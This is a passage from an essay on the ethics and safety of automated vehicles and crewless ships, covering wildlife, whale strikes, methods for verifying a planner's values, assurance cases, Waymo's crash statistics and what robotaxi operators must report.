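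Pedestrians are harder to accommodate. The two designs mostly avoid them, but a driver may have to walk away from a broken-down car, and road crews work on motorways at night. An unlit car gives these people, or a deer, no warning, so their safety depends entirely on its sensors. Tran and colleagues note that quiet electric vehicles are already a problem for animals that navigate by sound, and a dark one would be even harder to notice. Darkness could therefore help wildlife overall but make each encounter with a car more dangerous.

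On city streets, people also need light to find their way and to feel safe. Authorities could light pavements and crossings and leave more of the roadway dark. Stone and colleagues warn that dark roads would unfairly exclude poorer drivers if only expensive automated cars could use them.

### Whales and crewless ships

Few large ships sail without a crew yet, so most evidence about ships and whales comes from crewed ones. In 2007 Angelia Vanderlaan and Christopher Taggart estimated that a ship hitting a large whale at 15 knots has about an 80% chance of killing it, compared with about 20% at 8.6 knots. In 2008 the US government limited most ships of 65 feet or longer to 10 knots in certain areas and seasons to protect North Atlantic right whales. Travelling 100 nautical miles at 10 knots instead of 15 takes three hours and 20 minutes longer.

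A crewless ship could search for whales with underwater microphones and with thermal cameras, which can pick up their warm breath. But a whale may surface just ahead of the bow, and a large ship can need more than a kilometre to stop. The ship's speed before a whale appears therefore matters more than how it reacts afterwards, as with a car passing parked vehicles.

Slower ships are also quieter, and ship noise can drown out whales' calls. Russell Leaper estimated in 2019 that if the world's fleet sailed 10% more slowly, its underwater sound energy would fall by about 40%, its greenhouse gas emissions by 13% and the risk of hitting whales by perhaps half. Automation could make slow sailing cheaper, since a longer voyage would no longer add days of crew wages. But cargo owners still want early delivery, and routing software that counts only time and fuel would not account for where whales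 gather when setting a ship's speed.

### A job for planners or for manufacturers

One could object that protecting wildlife and darkness is the job of public authorities, which own most streetlights, build fences and wildlife crossings, and answer to voters. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to slow for toads would impose its own values on its customers, who might switch to a rival.

The objection is strongest for habitats. The Conversation's *Driverless cars could see humankind sprawl ever further into the countryside* warns that automated cars may encourage urban sprawl, because people who can work or sleep on the way may accept longer commutes. No setting in a car's planning software can stop a town from building houses on a meadow. Silva and Calabrese similarly argue that if authorities give automated cars their own lanes behind solid barriers, they will have to build passages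 over or under the lanes so that animals can still cross.

But authorities depend on what manufacturers build. A city can't switch off its streetlights if the cars on its roads need them to see, so a camera-only fleet could force it to keep them on for as long as the cars last. Manufacturers also decide how small an object must be before their software ignores it, and what a car does when a cat is underneath it. A town council could set a limit of 30 km/h on a road that toads cross on wet spring nights, and the cars could obey it automatically. Regulators could require every automated car to detect a 15-centimetre object from 20 metres away in darkness. The public would then decide how much protection animals get, and manufacturers would have to build cars that provide it.

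## Checking a design against the values it claims

A regulator can check on a test track whether a car detects a 15-centimetre object in the dark. It is harder to check a manufacturer's claim that its cars put a cyclist's safety ahead of a passenger's time, because nobody can observe a priority directly. An auditor has to infer the priority from the software's answers to test questions, the paths it plans, the design documents, or the fleet's record on the road.

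### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to build a short test of questions that any robot could take and only robots that share the tester's values should pass. The method treats values as weights on a list of features, and the person and the robot use the same list. A robot counts as aligned if, from any starting point, its behaviour scores within a small margin of the best possible behaviour when scored with the person's weights.

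The robot's weights only have to fall within an acceptable range, not match the person's, since infinitely many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. Each question narrows the range with a choice between two trajectories. Suppose the tester would accept any robot that values an extra metre of room for a cyclist at between 8 and 12 seconds of delay. One question offers the metre for 8 seconds, which the robot should accept, and another offers it for 12, which the robot should refuse. A robot that gets both right must be in the range. The software deletes redundant questions, such as one about 5 seconds, because any robot that would wait 8 seconds would also wait 5.

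In the main experiment, a simulated person with known weights compared up to 100 pairs of trajectories in a simple driving scene. The software turned the answers into a test, and the researchers gave it to a group of simulated robots that they tried to split about evenly between aligned and misaligned. The best tests sorted every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions.

For that 100% figure, the researchers classed a robot as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a pool of more than 1,000 questions of the same kind, leaving out those where the two trajectories were nearly equally good. The experiment therefore showed that six questions can replace a very long questionnaire, but not that the robots that passed would drive well.

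A pilot with real answers scored at best 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The only participants were the researchers. People sometimes answer inconsistently, so an aligned robot can fail a question that the person got "wrong". Dropping some of the closest comparisons helped because fewer aligned robots failed, but dropping more let too many misaligned robots pass.

The researchers also had to change how they labelled robots as aligned, because nobody knows a real person's weights. They looked at the best trajectory under each robot's weights and labelled the robot aligned if the path looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, since a robot that drives sensibly in an ordinary scene may not do so in situations it rarely reaches. Some of the errors may be in the labels rather than the test. Because the answers and the labels changed together, the drop from 100% to 72%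 doesn't show how well the test would work with a manufacturer's own customers.

The method also assumes that the robot answers questions using the same weights it uses to drive. When a planner has learned to drive from data and nobody can read its weights, the tester can only put it in situations and watch what it does. Brown and colleagues point out that exact verification is then impossible, because the planner might act differently the next time. They also prove that two specially designed environments would be enough to check a perfectly rational robot in every world with the same states and rewards. But the tester would need to be able to build any world and read the robot's complete plan for it, which no test track allows. And if the list of features leaves out exhaust, a robot that gives exhaust no weight can still answer every question correctly.

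### Scoring a path by the people it affects

An auditor can also skip the questions and examine the paths that the planner proposes. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each path by how well it suits a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. Their test scene is the familiar one of a car behind a cyclist at a double solid line, here with the cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit. The score is

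score = balance × (w_P × F_P + w_D × F_D + w_C × F_C)

The weights w add up to 1 and set how much each person counts. Each F is that person's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, averaged over the path. If the formulas use metres and seconds, the policymaker's satisfaction falls by 18% for each metre the car strays over the line. The driver's falls by 18% for each second spent behind the cyclist after the driver's patience runs out. The cyclist's falls by 18% for each metre the car is too close, and by another 18% for each second it follows too long.

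On those figures, driving a metre too close to a cyclist is no worse than following for one second too long, and few cyclists would agree. This may help explain why, with equal weights, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Putting most of the weight on the driver also favoured the small gap, while putting it on the cyclist favoured a large gap and putting it on the policymaker favoured staying behind. The invented satisfaction scores below reproduce this pattern. The last three columns give the weighted totals before the balance factor is applied.

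| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 36%, others 32% each | Policymaker 84%, others 8% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.817** | 0.808 | 0.918 |
| Medium gap | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.840 |
| Large gap | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.813 | **0.815** | 0.758 |
| Staying behind | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.683 | 0.678 | **0.924** |

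Raising the cyclist's weight from 33% to 36% moves the choice from the narrowest pass to the widest, skipping the medium one. The switch comes at just over 34%. An error of one or two percentage points in a survey of what people want could therefore change how much room the cyclist gets.

By contrast, the car obeys the solid line only when the policymaker has more than four fifths of the weight. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer may see a traffic rule as all or nothing, while their formula treats it as a matter of degree. A manufacturer that means to obey the law would do better to rule out illegal paths before scoring the rest.

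The balance factor is meant to stop anyone from being ignored. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when someone has no weight. But it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number, which changes their size but not which path ranks first. When the policymaker has 84% of the weight, the printed formula gives a balance of 0.09, and the car that stays behind the line scores 0.08 out of 1. A regulator could mistake that low score for bad driving, when it comes from the choice of weights. The formula should also be checked before it is reused, because for weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the paper reports a balance of 0.487, while its equation gives 0.404.

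The factor also protects only the people on the list. A neighbour who breathes the exhaust isn't on it, so a design isn't penalised for leaving the neighbour out.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such scores when they approve a vehicle, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. An auditor could also work backwards, as Bontempi's method does, from the path a car took to the weights that would explain it. This seems a reasonable way to check whether a planner follows its maker's declared weights. It can't show that the weights are right, and so far the evidence comes from one simulated car and one simulated cyclist.

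### An assurance case for cyclists

Neither method records who chose the weights, or whether anyone tested the car again after a software update. Safety engineers keep such records in an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Menon and Alexander extend the idea to ethics in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but designs that meet this standard can divide the risk differently between passengers and pedestrians. Choosing among them is an ethical decision that developers have had nowhere to record.

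Applying the case's five main claims to a promise that "cyclists bear no more added risk than passengers" first requires a definition of added risk. One option is the risk of overtaking minus the risk of staying behind. In the earlier example with three trajectories, a wide pass raised the cyclist's risk from 0.001 to 0.005 and the car's from 0.001 to 0.004. The cyclist's risk rose by more, so the wide pass would break the promise.

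The car could satisfy the promise by driving even further into the oncoming lane. If that left the cyclist's risk at 0.005 and raised the passengers' to 0.006, the passengers would bear more of the added risk, but nobody would be safer. The promise therefore needs a second condition that limits each person's risk, here to 0.003.

| Claim | What it means here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developers followed professional ethics | Engineers could challenge a risk limit and get an answer | Audit records, names of those who approved each limit |
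| The car's ethics are clearly specified and fit local law and expectations | Added risk means the increase over staying behind, and nobody's risk may exceed 0.003 | Traffic law, consultation with cyclists |
| The design reflects them | The planner rejects any pass that breaks either condition | A link from each condition to the code, and a software check for conflicting rules |
| The car meets the requirements | Thousands of passes, including at night, in wind and around children | Results from simulation and a test track, reported separately for each group |
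| The company finds and corrects new behaviour | Engineers repeat the tests after every update | Logs, complaints from cyclists |

The fourth claim is probably the weakest. If the testers estimate risk with the same model that the planner uses, the car will seem to pass the test even where the model is wrong. A model that ignores how a close pass can unsteady a cyclist would lead both the planner and the testers to underestimate the danger. Roadside cameras that measure passing distance would provide some independent evidence. Deaths would provide the most direct evidence, but they are too rare to wait for. To show with 95% confidence that a pass has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist, a fleet would need about 300 million passes without a death. The imaginary fleet in the first section, which makes 500 million passes a year, would take about seven months.

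A more basic objection is that the method accepts nearly any values that are legal and that the public might expect. A company could write an equally thorough case for putting its passengers first. Menon and Alexander do not recommend particular principles, but they argue that developers must tell the public, including pedestrians, about such choices so that people can consent to the risks they bear. Disclosure would help, but a cyclist who learns that a company's cars favour their passengers cannot easily avoid sharing the road with those cars.

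The same structure would work for pollution. Menon and Alexander list people living near the road among those exposed to a vehicle's risks and note that harm from a carcinogenic fuel may take years to appear. They had not yet tried their method on a real vehicle.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether new software is ready, then compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, compared with about 58 for human drivers if they had driven the same distance in the same places. That is a 95% reduction. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

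| Type of crash with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The Waymo figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. That partly explains the smaller improvement in rear-end crashes, since careful driving can't always stop another driver from running into the car.

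Crash counts for human drivers and robotaxis are not directly comparable, because robotaxi companies have had to report even scrapes, while human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It leaves out motorways.

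The reductions have held up as the mileage has grown. Two peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers used similar methods. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

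A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, is especially useful because peer review doesn't make authors independent. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents involving driverless and test vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of the actual crashes on public roads to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries.

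Teoh and colleagues found no clear improvement for cyclists, however. Waymo had three cyclist crashes in about 50 million miles, 1.19 times the human rate, but with so few crashes the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's newer comparison, which covers five times the distance, reports 9 injury crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 65. The results differ mainly because the two comparisons use different human crash rates. Teoh and colleagues use 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles, while Waymo's figures imply 0.24, even though Waymo counts only crashes that hurt someone.

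Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the figure for human drivers by almost half. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo weights its figures towards busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues also included suburbs. The weighting seems fair, since a robotaxi in central San Francisco meets far more bicycles than a car in an outer suburb, but the conclusion about cyclists depends heavily on it. Waymo publishes the data behind the weighting, so another research group could test it.

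Even then, the record couldn't show whether the added risk is greater for cyclists than for passengers, because federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not who suffered it or how many people were hurt.

### Deaths, drunk drivers and extra miles

Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper, a journalist and senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, as writing that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi is more or less likely to crash than a human driver on an equivalent trip. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that this is simply wrong. The Argument has the better case on crashes with injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, since data from the company, insurers' researchers and insurance claims all show large reductions. Zipper's doubts are more reasonable about deaths, other companies and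 the total number of crashes.

Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean six over Waymo's whole distance. If Waymo were twice as safe, the expected number would be three. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so three would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it.

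Individual deaths can also be hard to interpret. In *Data*, tucson.com reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and fled. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one belongs in its record, but it provides little evidence of how Waymo's software values a motorcyclist's life.

A system that beats the average driver may still fail the British test of a careful and competent one. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims offer a partial answer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer cars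 therefore explain little of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate careful drivers.

In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. Having fewer people to injure may be why injury crashes were 81% lower while crashes without injuries were only 63% lower. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any airbag fired were 82% lower. This shows that the cars avoid many severe crashes, as well as having fewer occupants to injure.

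The objection about added mileage is harder to dismiss. If robotaxis drive more miles than they replace, a lower crash rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased, which it considers unrealistic. That isn't the right threshold. What matters is how far robotaxis drive for each mile of human driving they replace:

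change in crashes = robotaxi miles × robotaxi crash rate − replaced miles × human crash rate

With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would leave the number of injury crashes unchanged if they drove 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6, miles for each mile they replaced. With 68% fewer reportable crashes, the break-even point is 1 / 0.32, or about 3.1 miles. The imaginary robotaxi fleet whose emissions rose drove 3.7 miles for each mile replaced, so at these crash rates it would reduce injury crashes by about a third but increase reportable crashes by 18%. Real ratios may well be lower, but nobody can calculate the net effect without knowing how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

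### What operators have to report

Most robotaxi companies can't be judged this way. Since 2021, NHTSA's standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). A company with ten reported crashes could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether it drove ten million miles or ten thousand.

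The crash reports also have problems. Several companies may report the same crash, so the 977 incidents came from 1,692 records. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part, and sometimes all, of nearly every description. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, which should exclude many scrapes. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make companies report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving counted separately.

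Environmental reporting is much more limited. The federal order covers crashes, but not most collisions with wild animals or a fleet's energy use, noise or exhaust. California collects robotaxi mileage, including miles driven without passengers, but exempts the companies from emissions reporting. A regulator there can look up a minor collision without injuries more easily than a fleet's monthly electricity use.

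Adding a few figures to the monthly report would narrow the gap and take little work. Operators already know how much electricity they buy and how many miles their cars drive empty. They could also report the animal strikes their sensors record, although the sensors would often miss smaller animals.

Some harms to people also do not appear in crash records. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, points out that none of them crashed, while human drivers kill about 115 people on an average day in the United States. The comparison is fair for crashes, but a car that blocks a junction can delay an ambulance several streets away, and the harm to the patient would not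 appear in any crash report. Menon and Alexander give this kind of delay as an example of harm far from its cause.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

A low injury rate doesn't prove that a company gave much weight to the people its cars might hit. In the Dresden experiments, a planner that counted only its own car's risk still achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk to others. A company might also have few cyclist injuries because it fears lawsuits, or because it avoids streets with many bicycles.

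It matters why a car keeps cyclists safe, because the result may not last when conditions change. Suppose two cars both pass cyclists at 1.5 metres. The first car's cost function penalises injuries to cyclists, while the second's penalises damage to the costly lidar that sticks out of its side. Their crash records are identical. Then both manufacturers switch to cheap sensors that sit flush with the bodywork, and the second car starts to pass at 80 centimetres.

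Testers could have found this out in advance by changing one thing at a time. In a simulation of the same pass with the sensor's price set to zero, a car that protects cyclists would leave just as much room. Removing the oncoming traffic from EthicAR's test scene would show whether the car still left enough room for the bicycle.

Conversely, a car with the right weights can do harm if it misjudges the chance that a person is ahead. Take the car that counts a missed pedestrian as 500 times as bad as a needless stop, and so brakes whenever that chance exceeds about 1 in 500. If the true chance is 1 in 50 but the software estimates 1 in 5,000, the car drives on. Raising the weight tenfold would just about make it brake here, but would also cause many needless stops elsewhere. The engineers should repair the detector instead. In Tempe, too, the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian,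 so a weight on pedestrians' lives could have helped her only if it also applied to objects the software couldn't identify.

If automated cars reliably leave cyclists plenty of room, more people may take up cycling. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 per million bicycle trips while the number of trips doubles from one million to two million. Total injuries would rise from 10 to 14, even though the average trip would be safer. A city that looked only at the total might conclude that the cars had put cyclists in more danger.
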